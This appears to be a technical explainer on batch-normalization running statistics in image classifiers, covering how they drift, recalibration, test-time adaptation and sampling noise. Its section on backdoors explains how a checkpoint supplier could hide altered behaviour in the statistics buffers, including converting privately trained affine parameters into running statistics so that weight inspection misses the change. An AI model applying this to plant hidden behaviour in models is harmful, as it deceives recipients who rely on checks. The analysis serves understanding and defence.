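# Normalization statistics as a way to change a model's behaviour

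## What are normalization statistics, and how can they change without training?

Normalization statistics are means and variances that a neural network uses to rescale its internal signals. Many image classifiers store them beside their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training usually means gradient descent, an algorithm that changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The stored statistics summarize data that has passed through the network, so they can change while every weight stays fixed, and the classifier's answers can change with them.

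### Channels, batches and the formula

A convolutional image classifier processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the input contains the pattern it detects, such as an edge at a certain angle. A layer may have 64 channels or several hundred. A batch is a group of inputs that the network processes together, largely because modern hardware can process 32 images at once much faster than it can process them one at a time.

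Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that puts every channel on a common scale. They wanted faster training: while the early layers of a network are still changing, the later ones keep receiving inputs with a shifting distribution and have to readjust. With the new layer and a few other changes to the recipe, their photo classifier reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. The layer applies one formula to every number x in a channel:

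y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel. During training, the layer computes them from the current batch, over all images and all grid positions. For 32 images and a channel of 56 by 56 positions, it computes one mean and one variance from 100,352 numbers. The constant ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 0.00001 in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. γ and β, called the affine parameters, are a scale and a shift that gradient descent learns along with the weights, one pair per channel. Ioffe and Szegedy added them so that the layer could undo its own normalization where that helped the network.

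The source of μ matters because changing μ alone can change the sign of a layer's output. In a channel with μ = 2, σ² = 4, γ = 1 and β = 0, ignoring ε, an input of 3 gives an output of 0.5. If only the mean changes, to 4, the same input gives −0.5. Many networks follow this layer with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and in those networks the next layer would receive 0 instead of 0.5.

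### Training mode and evaluation mode

In training mode, a batch-normalization layer normalizes its inputs with batch statistics, the mean and variance of the current batch. It also uses them to update a stored mean and variance for each channel, called the running statistics. In evaluation mode, the layer normalizes with the running statistics and does not update them.

The second setting exists because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a finished model's output to depend only on its input. In training mode, an image's normalized values also depend on the other images in its batch. *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* (2026) calls the training-mode layer a "cross-sample coupler" because a disturbance in one example spreads to all the others through the shared mean and variance. Holding the running statistics fixed removes this coupling.

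In evaluation mode the formula also reduces to a straight line, y = ax + b, with a = γ/√(σ² + ε) and b = β − aμ. Raising the stored mean by δ lowers the output by aδ, just as lowering β by aδ would. Changing the stored variance has the same effect as changing γ. The running statistics are therefore a second way to set each channel's slope and offset, which training normally sets through the affine parameters. Changing these statistics can silence a channel, amplify it or move its threshold, but it cannot change a filter's weights. It also cannot flip the sign of a slope, because a variance is never negative.

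PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* registers γ and β as parameters, which a training algorithm can adjust, and the running mean and variance as buffers, which gradient descent does not update. A checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) normally holds both. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, a review of the layer's pitfalls, Wu and Johnson (2021) point out that gradient descent doesn't use the running statistics either, but argue that they still count as trained on data, by a different algorithm. That seems right. In what follows, "no training" means no gradient step and no change to a weight, though data may still have shaped the result.

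The common alternatives are layer, group and RMS normalization, which compute their statistics from each input separately and store none. Large language models generally use layer or RMS normalization, so they have no running statistics to change.

### How fast the running statistics move

In training mode, every batch moves the stored mean a little towards its own:

μ ← (1 − m)μ + mμ_batch

The variance follows the same rule. PyTorch's default is m = 0.1, so each batch replaces 10% of the stored value. After k batches, 0.9^k of the original value remains, or about 35% after 10 batches and just under 10% after 22. If a channel's stored mean is 0 and the new batches all have a mean of 5, the stored mean reaches roughly 3.3 after 10 batches and 4.5 after 22.

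New batches replace the old statistics just as quickly whether the model was originally trained for 500 batches or 100,000. At 32 images per batch, 22 batches contain only 704 images.

PyTorch calls m "momentum", but in TensorFlow's *tf.keras.layers.BatchNormalization* "momentum" means the share of the old value that the layer keeps. A user who carries a setting of 0.9 from TensorFlow to PyTorch therefore gets a layer that replaces 90% of each statistic's old value at every batch.

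Instead of keeping a moving average, one can freeze the weights, pass a chosen dataset through the network and average the statistics, weighting every batch equally. Ioffe and Szegedy specified this method for the end of training and mentioned moving averages as a way to track accuracy during training, but the moving average became standard in software libraries. Wu and Johnson compared the two on ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The moving average lags because it includes values from earlier versions of the weights. Thirty epochs (passes through the training data) into a run with very large batches, the network misclassified 52.8% of validation images with moving averages and about 39.4% with recomputed statistics, using the same weights. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to a few tenths of a percentage point. Between 1,000 and 10,000 images were enough to recompute the statistics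 stably.

"Exact" recomputation gives exact statistics only for a network with one normalization layer and one batch. Deeper layers receive activations that earlier layers have normalized with each batch's own statistics, which differ from the averages the model will use afterwards. Small batches make this worse. Wu and Johnson used 10,000 images to recompute the statistics of a ResNet-50 that had normalized over two images at a time in training. The model's error was 34.4% when they fed the images through in pairs for the recomputation, and 32.0% when they used batches of 100 or more.

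### Events that change the statistics

The most common cause is probably a model left in training mode. In *Resnet101 sensitive to previous evaluations in train mode?*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, a user ran one image through a pretrained ResNet-101 in training mode without updating any weights, then switched back to evaluation mode and ran the same image again. An output score had changed from 13.77 to 13.30. *Model shows different predictions after training without weight update* describes the same effect in DenseNet-121, where another user had turned off gradients for every parameter.

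Turning off gradients doesn't stop the running statistics from updating, because the update happens in the forward pass, when the network computes its output. PyTorch's *inference_mode*, the manual page for a setting that disables gradient tracking, warns that the setting does not put the model in evaluation mode. The user has to do that separately. Otherwise, according to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the running statistics may update on validation data, so testing a model can change it.

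Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can also change the statistics of layers whose weights are frozen. People often freeze all the weights except those of the last layer. The forum question *Is it necessary to set BatchNorm to eval mode* quotes code from PyTorch's official tutorial that does this and then puts the whole model in training mode, so the frozen layers keep updating their running statistics. The person who answered confirmed this and guessed that it might even help when the new data looks different from the old. In TensorFlow, since version 2.0, freezing a batch-normalization layer also makes it run in inference mode, the library's name for evaluation mode, so its running statistics stop updating.

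Statistics and affine parameters can be frozen independently, and some engineers instead freeze only the statistics. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a driving system whose later training batches all mixed clean and noisy sensor data. Its running statistics drifted to a blend that matched neither, and under severe corruption part of the network stopped responding. The fix was to freeze the statistics while the affine parameters kept learning.

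A one-sided batch can do more damage. *PURGE* (2026) presents a method of machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Early runs used batches from a single class with the batch-normalization layers in training mode, and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fell to 21.6% within a few hundred iterations. Unlearning was also changing the weights, so the drop alone does not show that normalization caused it. Switching the batch-normalization layers to evaluation mode fixed the problem at once, which is stronger evidence that it did.

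People also change the statistics on purpose. Recalibration means recomputing the running statistics from chosen data while keeping every trained weight fixed. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils* includes a function for this. The function resets the stored values, switches the model to training mode and makes one pass through the data the caller provides. It weights each batch equally and needs no labels.

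In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) used recalibration to repair small network-intrusion detectors after pruning 80% of the weights in each layer and fine-tuning the rest. Their macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts each of 34 traffic types equally, had fallen from 0.542 to 0.271. Recomputing the running statistics on 200 batches of unlabelled training data raised it to 0.502. Replacing only the means produced the same gain, and nearly all of it came from the first normalization layer, where a few channels had stored means far from their true values. In models whose first layer Biswas had left unpruned, the same procedure changed the score by only about 0.001, so recalibration helped only because it corrected bad statistics.

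Recalibration is easy to miss afterwards if you compare only the models' trained parameters. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) recalibrates networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and includes an automatic test that every trained parameter is exactly equal before and after. The test passes, even though the recalibrated network computes a different function.

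Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed model to unlabelled inputs as they arrive, can make even fewer lasting changes to the model. Some of the methods in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) normalize with batch statistics and leave the stored statistics unchanged.

Finally, someone can edit the running statistics directly in a saved checkpoint. They are stored as arrays of numbers, so a few lines of code can overwrite them without passing any data through the network. The person editing them can also choose values that no real dataset would produce.

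### Backdoors, and who could exploit the statistics

All of these events, except perhaps the last, can happen by accident or in good faith. The security question is whether somebody could manipulate them, in particular to create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might label ordinary road signs correctly but read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a small yellow square is stuck to it. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because their images do not contain the square.

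The risk depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who only supplies inputs, such as a user who uploads images to a service, cannot influence the statistics of a model that runs in evaluation mode with fixed values. But if the operator normalizes with batch statistics, one person's images can affect the results of others in the same batch. If the operator lets the running statistics update during use, those images can affect the results of everyone who comes later.

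Someone who supplies fine-tuning or recalibration data has more influence, since that data directly determines μ_batch. At PyTorch's default setting, 22 batches are enough to replace nine-tenths of a stored mean, and a full recalibration discards the old value. Correct labels don't prevent this, because the calculation doesn't use them. But the supplier can only produce statistics that actual inputs yield when passed through the existing filters. Changing one channel's mean will usually change many others, and the supplier can't change the weights unless the victim also trains on the data.

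Someone who supplies the checkpoint faces neither limit. They can write any value into any channel, and can train the weights beforehand to respond to those values in a particular way. They could also put an ordinary backdoor in the weights, so using the statistics helps them mainly when the recipient inspects the weights but not the buffers, or when the recipient's later recalibration would complete the attack.

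## How much does behaviour change when only the statistics change?

Replacing the running statistics of an image classifier can cut its accuracy from about 90% to under 4% without changing any weights. *Testing the "Benign Running Statistics" Hypothesis* (Saffarini, 2026) reports this result from an experiment on 22 trained models covering four convolutional architectures and three datasets.

### Normalizing an image with one class's statistics

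Saffarini classified test images under three conditions. In the global condition, the model kept its usual running statistics, which average over all classes. In the same-class condition, Saffarini replaced them with statistics from the test image's own class, so a photo of a cat went through a network normalized for cats. In the wrong-class condition, the statistics came from a different class, such as trucks for a photo of a cat.

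Engineers usually treat the running statistics as a harmless approximation. If that is right, replacing them should hurt accuracy as any unfamiliar data does, and more so the further the new values are from the old ones. Same-class statistics should then do no more harm than wrong-class statistics. Saffarini's argument is that same-class statistics are closer to the global ones, but the prediction doesn't need that premise. If every class serves equally often as the wrong one, both conditions use the same sets of statistics and differ only in which images those statistics are applied to.

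On CIFAR-10, a small residual network (a common type of convolutional classifier) scored 65.4% with wrong-class statistics and 3.5% with same-class statistics. The gap was consistent across ten pairs of measurements (t = −39.1), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The lower score is also well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network still had some information about its input and systematically avoided the right answer.

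### Why an image's own class does the most damage

In this example, a single channel has values that centre on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The global mean is 0, and a later layer can tell the classes apart by the sign of the output. The table shows each class's average output after the normalization layer subtracts different means, with the scale unchanged.

| Class centre | Subtracting the global mean | Subtracting its own mean | Subtracting the other class's mean |
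|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

Subtracting each class's own mean moves both classes to 0, so the later layer can't separate them. Subtracting the other class's mean moves each class further out on its correct side, even though both replacements shift the stored mean by exactly 1. Saffarini shows algebraically that if μ_c is the mean of class c, then the average of x − μ_c over that class is always zero.

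This also suggests why accuracy fell below the guessing rate for ten classes. Each class has a typical pattern of channel means, which provides much of the evidence the later layers use. Subtracting the cat pattern from a cat image removes the typical evidence for "cat", so the model chooses among the other nine labels. Subtracting the truck pattern instead leaves the evidence for "cat" in place but still does some damage, probably because the outputs fall outside the range the later layers were trained on.

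An older experiment shows the same mechanism in reverse. *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure* (2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network that normalized with batch statistics over ten images, one from each class. The experimenters replaced one image at a time with an image that the network normally misclassified. Each time, the network assigned the new image to the class that was now missing. This fits the one-channel example. In a batch without cats, the channels that respond to cats have lower means, so after subtraction every image in the batch looks slightly more like a cat.

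The one-channel example is seriously incomplete, however, because all the damage in it comes from the mean. When Saffarini replaced only the means with same-class values, the network kept 76.7% accuracy. Replacing only the variances reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and replacing both reduced it to 2.8%. Replacing the variances therefore did more harm than replacing the means, although changing the variance in a single channel cannot change the sign of anything centred on a global mean of 0.

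The way variances add up may be part of the explanation. A channel's global variance is the average variance within the classes plus the variance between their means. Suppose each class in the example has a variance of 0.25. The global variance is then 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and a layer that divides by the class's own standard deviation produces outputs about 2.2 times too large. Repeated over many layers, that could push signals far out of range. But wrong-class variances are also too small on average, and the wrong-class swap left 65.4%, so amplification can't explain everything. Perhaps the channels that respond to cats also vary most among cat images. Cat variances would then shrink the channels that identify a cat and amplify the rest. Saffarini's results are compatible with that idea but do not test it.

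### Why many layers together do more than their sum

Saffarini also replaced the statistics of one layer at a time. The resulting drops in accuracy, added up over all layers, came to 29.4 percentage points. Replacing the statistics in every layer at once cost 86.8 points, 2.95 times as much, and the pattern held in three separately trained networks. (The 86.8-point drop ended at 2.8%, which puts the intact network at 89.6%.)

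Saffarini attributes the effect to damage that multiplies from layer to layer. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, describe a related failure. Pruning removes weights, which shrinks the variance of each layer's signals, but the normalization layers still divide by the old, larger values. If each of 25 layers preserves 90% of the variance, only 0.9^25, or about 7%, remains after the last one. The final layers then produce almost the same output for every image. Saikumar and Varghese tested a correction on ResNeXt-101, a large image classifier, with 80% of its weights removed. Without training any weights, the correction raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 classes, from under 4.1% to 78.9%.

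Saffarini's factor of 2.95 could also arise if the layers' effects add rather than multiply, because accuracy counts an image as right until another class overtakes the correct one. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 and replacing the statistics in each of ten layers reduces that lead by 0.15. Changing any single layer leaves the answer unchanged, but changing all ten reverses it, so the single-layer drops in accuracy sum to zero even though the damage is purely additive. Measuring the lead after each replacement would distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a test that alters one layer at a time can badly underestimate the effect of changing the whole network.

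### How much the controls rule out

Saffarini ran three further tests to exclude other explanations, and all three prove less than they seem to.

The first was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features. It reached at least 99.7% accuracy on features computed with the replaced statistics. Saffarini concludes that the earlier layers still worked and that the class information had survived. But the intact network scores only about 89.6%, so a probe that scored ten points higher on features from a damaged copy was probably using another source for the answer.

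The replaced statistics may themselves add class information to the features, because the true label determined which statistics were used. Every cat image was normalized with cat statistics and every truck image with truck statistics. For example, when the one-channel layer receives a blank input of 0, it outputs +1 if the stored mean is −1, and −1 if the stored mean is +1. A probe could separate these two outputs perfectly, although the input contains nothing to classify. In a deep network, this can happen even after an early layer has removed the real class signal, because later layers subtract class-specific means from whatever reaches them.

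One objection is that normalization statistics may contain little information about classes. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared statistics from different batches of ImageNet photos in one layer of a ResNet-50. The statistics were very similar across batches with different content, but adding noise to the photos changed them more. The paper concluded that the statistics mostly reflect style. But a batch drawn from the whole of ImageNet mixes many classes, whose differences largely average out. Saffarini's statistics each came from a single class, which avoids this averaging.

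A better probe experiment would pair images and statistics at random, then check whether the probe's predictions match the image's class or the class that supplied the statistics. The features survived if the predictions match the image's class, but if they match the statistics' class, the 99.7% is little evidence about the network. A probe scored on images from the network's own training set could also reach such a figure without any leak.

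Biswas ran a cleaner version of this test on the pruned intrusion detectors described above, whose stored means had drifted during fine-tuning. It was cleaner because no labels were used to choose the statistics. For each type of traffic that the detectors had stopped recognizing, Biswas fitted a linear probe and tested it on records that neither the probe nor the detector had seen. Every probe ranked a record of the right type above a record of another type more than 90% of the time, almost as often as on an unpruned detector. Retraining only the final layer brought macro-F1 back to 0.526, against 0.542 before pruning. At least in these detectors, the information was still in the network, but the last layer could no longer use it.

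The second control replaced batch normalization with group normalization, and the networks were unaffected. This outcome was certain in advance because they had no running statistics to replace, so it can't show whether another disturbance of the same size would have done equal harm. The wrong-class condition provides much better evidence on that question. A more demanding control would override the statistics that a group-normalization network computes for an image with averages from the image's own class.

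For the third, Saffarini used temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's output scores by the same positive number. This reduced the calibration error, the average gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy, from 0.394 to 0.151. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because it preserves the order of the scores. Before scaling, the damaged network was highly overconfident, so no one would have noticed the damage from its confidence scores.

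The main result still holds, because the gap between 3.5% and 65.4% depends on comparing same-class with wrong-class statistics, and that comparison is sound.

### A diagnostic, and not yet an attack

To choose same-class statistics, Saffarini had to know the correct label of every image before the network classified it. A real attacker would need the same knowledge, plus the ability to rewrite the stored values between images, and someone with that much access could change the answers directly.

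A fixed edit is more realistic. Suppose somebody permanently writes the cat statistics into a CIFAR-10 checkpoint. Cat images are then normalized with statistics from their own class, and all other images with statistics from the wrong class. If Saffarini's averages held for each class, the model would recognize about 3.5% of cats and 65.4% of other images. Overall accuracy would fall by 30 points to about 59%, which any routine test would reveal.

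Same-class statistics can also arise without anyone knowing a label. Biswas evaluated the pruned detectors with batch statistics on the test records in their original order. Macro-F1 was between 0.04 and 0.05 for all five models, but about 0.51 when the same records were shuffled. Neighbouring records come from the same recording of network traffic, so many batches probably contained mostly one class, which made their statistics close to same-class statistics. Biswas treated the first result as an evaluation design mistake and replaced it, but it looks like an accidental repetition of Saffarini's finding on a different kind of data.

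### Moving the statistics step by step

Saffarini's replacement changes every channel in every layer at once. Biswas's study shows how much a smaller error can do. After recalibrating each pruned detector, Biswas had two versions of its statistics, saved and recalibrated, for the same set of weights. The next step was to move gradually from one to the other:

μ(t) = (1 − t)μ_saved + tμ_recalibrated

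The variances followed the same rule. The detector used its saved statistics at t = 0 and the recalibrated ones at t = 1, and it was also tested at steps of 0.1 in between.

Average macro-F1 over five detectors rose from 0.271 at the start to 0.365 at t = 0.3, 0.429 at t = 0.5, 0.463 at t = 0.7 and 0.502 at the end. The first 30% of the path brought 41% of the recovery and the last 30% brought 17%. The average supports Biswas's conclusion that the damage grows in proportion to the error in the statistics, with no threshold, but the five detectors differed greatly. Over the full path, the most damaged detector rose from 0.009 to 0.519 and the least damaged only from 0.405 to 0.475. The average could rise fairly smoothly even if each detector's score jumped at a different point, so a small error in one model's statistics could still do a lot of harm.

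The errors were small and rare. Biswas measured each one in standard deviations of the channel's own values. Among the first-layer channels that still received any input, the median error was 0.001 standard deviations, 95% of channels were off by no more than 0.33, and the largest error was 0.77. A few moderately wrong numbers had therefore caused most of the macro-F1 loss that recalibration reversed in the detectors. Recalibration also reduced the share of harmless traffic flagged as an attack from 56.3% to 33.3%, close to the unpruned models' 28.6%. The number of badly damaged traffic types fell from 17 to 1.

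The variances mattered little here, unlike in Saffarini's experiment, because the saved ones were already close to their recalibrated values.

How much recalibration can recover depends on what the remaining weights can still compute. It recovered 85% of the lost macro-F1 in these detectors, but only 44% to 65% in a fully connected network with a similarly pruned first layer, and 38% on a second traffic dataset. When Biswas recalibrated the convolutional detectors directly after pruning, before any fine-tuning, macro-F1 went from 0.008 to 0.006. Saikumar and Varghese's large image classifiers, by contrast, recovered without any fine-tuning. A likely reason is that pruning had left only 38 of the 192 weights in the detectors' first layer and cut almost half of its filters off from the input. New statistics can rescale a filter's output but can't restore its ability to detect a pattern.

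### Why statistics from attacked images do not protect a model

A harder test is whether new statistics can give a model an ability it did not learn in training. One such ability is resistance to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes, often invisible to people, calculated to make a classifier fail. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on such images.

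Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, tried to make a model robust to adversarial examples by changing only its statistics. They updated the running statistics of a normally trained ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, by passing adversarial examples through it. They then attacked the updated model with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The original model misclassified 99.8% of the attacked images. The updated model misclassified 99.9%, or 99.6% if they reset the old statistics first, which is two fewer errors than the original model made on the 1,000 test images. Error on ordinary images rose from 4.1% to more than 6%.

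Updating the statistics and also training the affine parameters on adversarial examples lowered the error under attack to 70.5%. Adversarial training of the whole network lowered it to 58.4%.

A later study separated the two ingredients in a model that did have some resistance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary and attacked images together. The two kinds of image shared all filters but had separate normalization layers, each with its own statistics and affine parameters. After training, the researchers recombined the parts and measured accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with these results:

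| Affine parameters trained on | Running statistics | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | Original | 51.33% |
| Attacked images | Recomputed from ordinary images | 51.75% |
| Attacked images | Copied from the layers for ordinary images | 17.1% |
| Ordinary images | Original | 0.32% |
| Ordinary images | Recomputed from attacked images | 0.00% |

With the affine parameters fixed, recomputing the statistics in the same network gave almost the same resistance whether the images were ordinary or attacked. Copying the statistics from the other set of layers removed two-thirds of the resistance, because those statistics described signals produced by different affine parameters. In this experiment, no choice of data for the statistics could make a network resistant unless training had already done so.

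Some results seem to conflict with this. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that switching from running statistics to batch statistics raised accuracy on attacked MNIST images (handwritten digits) from 7% to 69%. However, the test used only one fairly simple attack, and such attacks can overstate a model's robustness. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks scored 49.75% against a simple attack and 7.03% against AutoAttack. If the attacker in the MNIST test designed the images for a model with running statistics, the images would also have been poorly matched to the model after the switch, and an attacker who knew about the switch could adapt. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021), which tests a defence that adjusts the model during use, reports that updating the statistics helped normally trained models and hurt adversarially trained ones.

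Statistics can matter more if they differ while the weights are still training. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), keeping two sets of running statistics during adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 53.86% to 56.91%. This gain isn't the effect of statistics alone, because the weights were also learned under a different normalization.

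The failure that Walter and colleagues observed comes from how they obtained the statistics, and not from any limit on what the stored numbers can do. In evaluation mode, the statistics set each channel's slope and offset just as the affine parameters do. Suppose that training the affine parameters has produced a useful slope a′ and offset b′. Someone can restore the original γ and β and still get exactly the same layer by storing

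σ′² = (γ/a′)² − ε and μ′ = (β − b′)/a′

With γ = 1 and β = 0, for instance, and ignoring ε, a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 1 require a variance of 4 and a mean of −2. The conversion works for any nonzero slope that has the same sign as γ and is not so steep that the variance would have to be negative. If its slopes meet these conditions, the model with 70.5% error under attack could be rewritten as the original model with different running statistics.

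Adjusting only the slopes and offsets can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Walter and colleagues also trained only the normalization layers of a ResNet-20, leaving its filters random. It classified about 54% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. Some slopes may have changed sign during training, which statistics can't imitate, so changing the statistics alone might not reach 54%. Still, statistics averaged over real images produce only a small part of the behaviour that the stored numbers can produce. Someone editing a checkpoint can train the affine parameters in private, convert them into running statistics and deliver a file in which only those statistics have changed.

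## Why do people recalibrate, and when does a small or one-sided batch do harm?

People recalibrate because it takes little computation and helps a model regain accuracy on images that differ from its training data. Blur, noise and fading shift the means and variances inside a network, and a batch of unlabelled images is enough to measure the shift. But if the batch has too few images, or mostly one class, the new statistics can make the model less accurate than the old ones did.

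### What new statistics can repair

Fading is the easiest damage to repair. Suppose every pixel keeps only a fifth of its difference from mid-grey. A filter in the first layer multiplies pixels by fixed weights and adds up the results, so each of its outputs becomes a fifth of its former value plus a constant. The mean computed from the faded images changes in the same way, and the standard deviation shrinks to a fifth. Normalizing with these statistics removes both the constant and the scaling, so the next layer receives almost exactly what it would have received from the original image.

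*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* tests this on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 33.9% of the most heavily faded images with its stored statistics and 86.9% with batch statistics over 64 images. Under heavy random noise, accuracy rose less, from 25.8% to 66.2%, probably because new statistics can rescale a noisy signal but can't separate the image from the noise. Under JPEG compression, which discards detail, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.4%.

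The method became a standard baseline in 2020, when Schneider, Rusak and colleagues applied it to ImageNet-C, which corrupts ImageNet photos in the same 15 ways, in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. Recomputing the statistics of a ResNet-50 from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity lowered its average error from 60.8% to 49.3%. Blending the old statistics with those from batches of only eight images lowered it to 51.4%. They also found consistent improvements across 25 pretrained models from a PyTorch library.

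On corrupted images, a ResNet-50 with batch normalization did worse than one with group normalization when it used its stored statistics, but better when those were replaced with new ones. The score is a model's error relative to that of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so lower is better. The batch-normalization model scored 76.7 with its stored statistics and 62.2 with new ones. The group-normalization model, which has no running statistics, scored 72.4.

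Very large training sets removed the benefit. New statistics improved one large classifier's score from 66.6 to 56.7 (lower is better). When the same architecture had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its score hardly moved (51.7 to 51.6), and a bigger model with the same pretraining got worse (45.7 to 47.3).

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, trace the method to Schneider's group and to Nado and colleagues, who studied it in the same year under the name "prediction-time batch normalization". They repeated the test on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with a larger network and batches of 200. At the highest severity, new statistics raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%. Averaged over all severities, the gain was 25.9 percentage points for noise, 14.4 for blur and only 4.6 for weather effects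 such as snow and fog.

Accuracy fell in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes, such as slightly brighter images, on which the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* reports a larger loss on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected images with no artificial corruption, where accuracy fell from 89.2% to 85.8%. Replacing the statistics introduces some error, and in such cases there is little shift to correct.

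### TENT adds a gradient step

TENT, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, combines new statistics with a little training. For each incoming batch it normalizes with batch statistics, then takes one gradient step on the affine parameters to reduce the average entropy of the predictions:

L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p(c | x_i) log p(c | x_i)

Here B is the number of images in the batch and p(c | x_i) is the probability that the model assigns to class c for image x_i. Entropy measures how undecided the model is. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90–10 prediction. TENT needs no labels because it only makes the model more decisive, so it can also make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

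In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, TENT improved average accuracy by 13.3 points and new statistics alone improved it by 12.2, so TENT's gradient step accounted for less than a tenth of the gain. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) also attributes most of the gain from test-time adaptation in networks with batch normalization to new statistics. Other methods use a "teacher", a second copy of the model whose predictions guide the copy that is adapting. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports worse overall performance when the teacher's statistics were frozen at their stored values.

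### Sampling noise, and how blending limits it

A batch mean is only an estimate of the true mean. If a channel's values have standard deviation σ, the mean of n independent values is typically off by the standard error, σ/√n, which is 0.25σ for 16 values and 0.09σ for 128. The variance estimate is noisier. For normally distributed values, its typical error is about 37% of the true variance at n = 16 and 13% at n = 128.

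An image contributes thousands of values to a channel, but they are not independent, because neighbouring positions have similar values. The safe choice is to let n be the number of images. The error in the mean is then at most σ/√n, and usually smaller.

Schneider and colleagues reduced this noise by blending the old statistics with the new ones:

μ = (N/(N+n))μ_stored + (n/(N+n))μ_new

The variance follows the same rule. N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With N = 16, a single new image gets 6% of the weight, 16 images get half and 128 get 89%. At N = 0 the layer uses only the new images' statistics, and as N grows without limit the result approaches the stored statistics. PyTorch's update rule has the same form, with m = n/(N+n). For batches of 32, its default of m = 0.1 corresponds to N = 288. But PyTorch updates its previous result with each batch, whereas Schneider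 and colleagues start from the training statistics each time.

The best N depends on how far the true mean has moved. Call that distance d. The blend keeps a share N/(N+n) of the old error d and a share n/(N+n) of the sampling noise, so its expected squared error is

(N/(N+n))²d² + (n/(N+n))²σ²/n

This is smallest at N = σ²/d². The best N is therefore 4 for a shift of half a standard deviation and 100 for a shift of a tenth. Schneider and colleagues recommend values between 8 and 128 when n is below 32, which would be ideal for shifts between about 0.35σ and 0.09σ. Nobody knows d in advance, and it differs from channel to channel, so using one N for the whole network is a compromise.

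Without blending, the ResNet-50 needed about eight images per batch before new statistics beat the old ones, and the benefit levelled off between 16 and 32 images. With blending at N = 16, even one image improved the score from 76.7 to 71.4 (lower is better).

The same trade-off appears outside vision. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) studies a model that recognizes hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles. A small weight on the new statistics worked best after a few repetitions of the gestures, and a larger weight worked best after more repetitions. The formula above automatically increases this weight as n grows.

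### Why a larger batch does not cure skew

A larger batch reduces sampling noise because random errors cancel, but it doesn't remove the error caused by a wrong mix of classes. If q_c is the share of class c in the incoming data and μ_c is that class's mean in a given channel, the expected batch mean is Σ q_c μ_c, which does not depend on the batch size n.

In the earlier one-channel example, the two classes were centred on −1 and +1, each with a variance of 0.25. The table gives the expected batch mean and its standard error for images from a balanced source and from a source where 90% belong to the second class.

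| Images in the batch | Balanced source | 90% from one class |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 ± 0.28 | 0.8 ± 0.20 |
| 128 | 0 ± 0.10 | 0.8 ± 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 0 ± 0.03 | 0.8 ± 0.02 |

With the skewed source, a larger batch only makes the layer settle more precisely on the wrong mean.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* measured both problems on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A ResNet-50 trained only on the photos classified the other three styles. In the shuffled condition, the styles arrived one after another, with each style's images in random order. In the grouped condition, each style's images arrived class by class, so most batches contained a single class. The last column shows accuracy when the model also averaged its predictions for each image and its mirror image.

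| Statistics | Order | Batch size | Accuracy | With mirror images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Either | 64 | 50.88% | 50.90% |
| Batch | Shuffled | 16 | 57.18% | 58.49% |
| Batch | Shuffled | 64 | 58.17% | 59.53% |
| Batch | Shuffled | 128 | 58.80% | 59.87% |
| Batch | Grouped by class | 64 | 22.65% | 22.58% |

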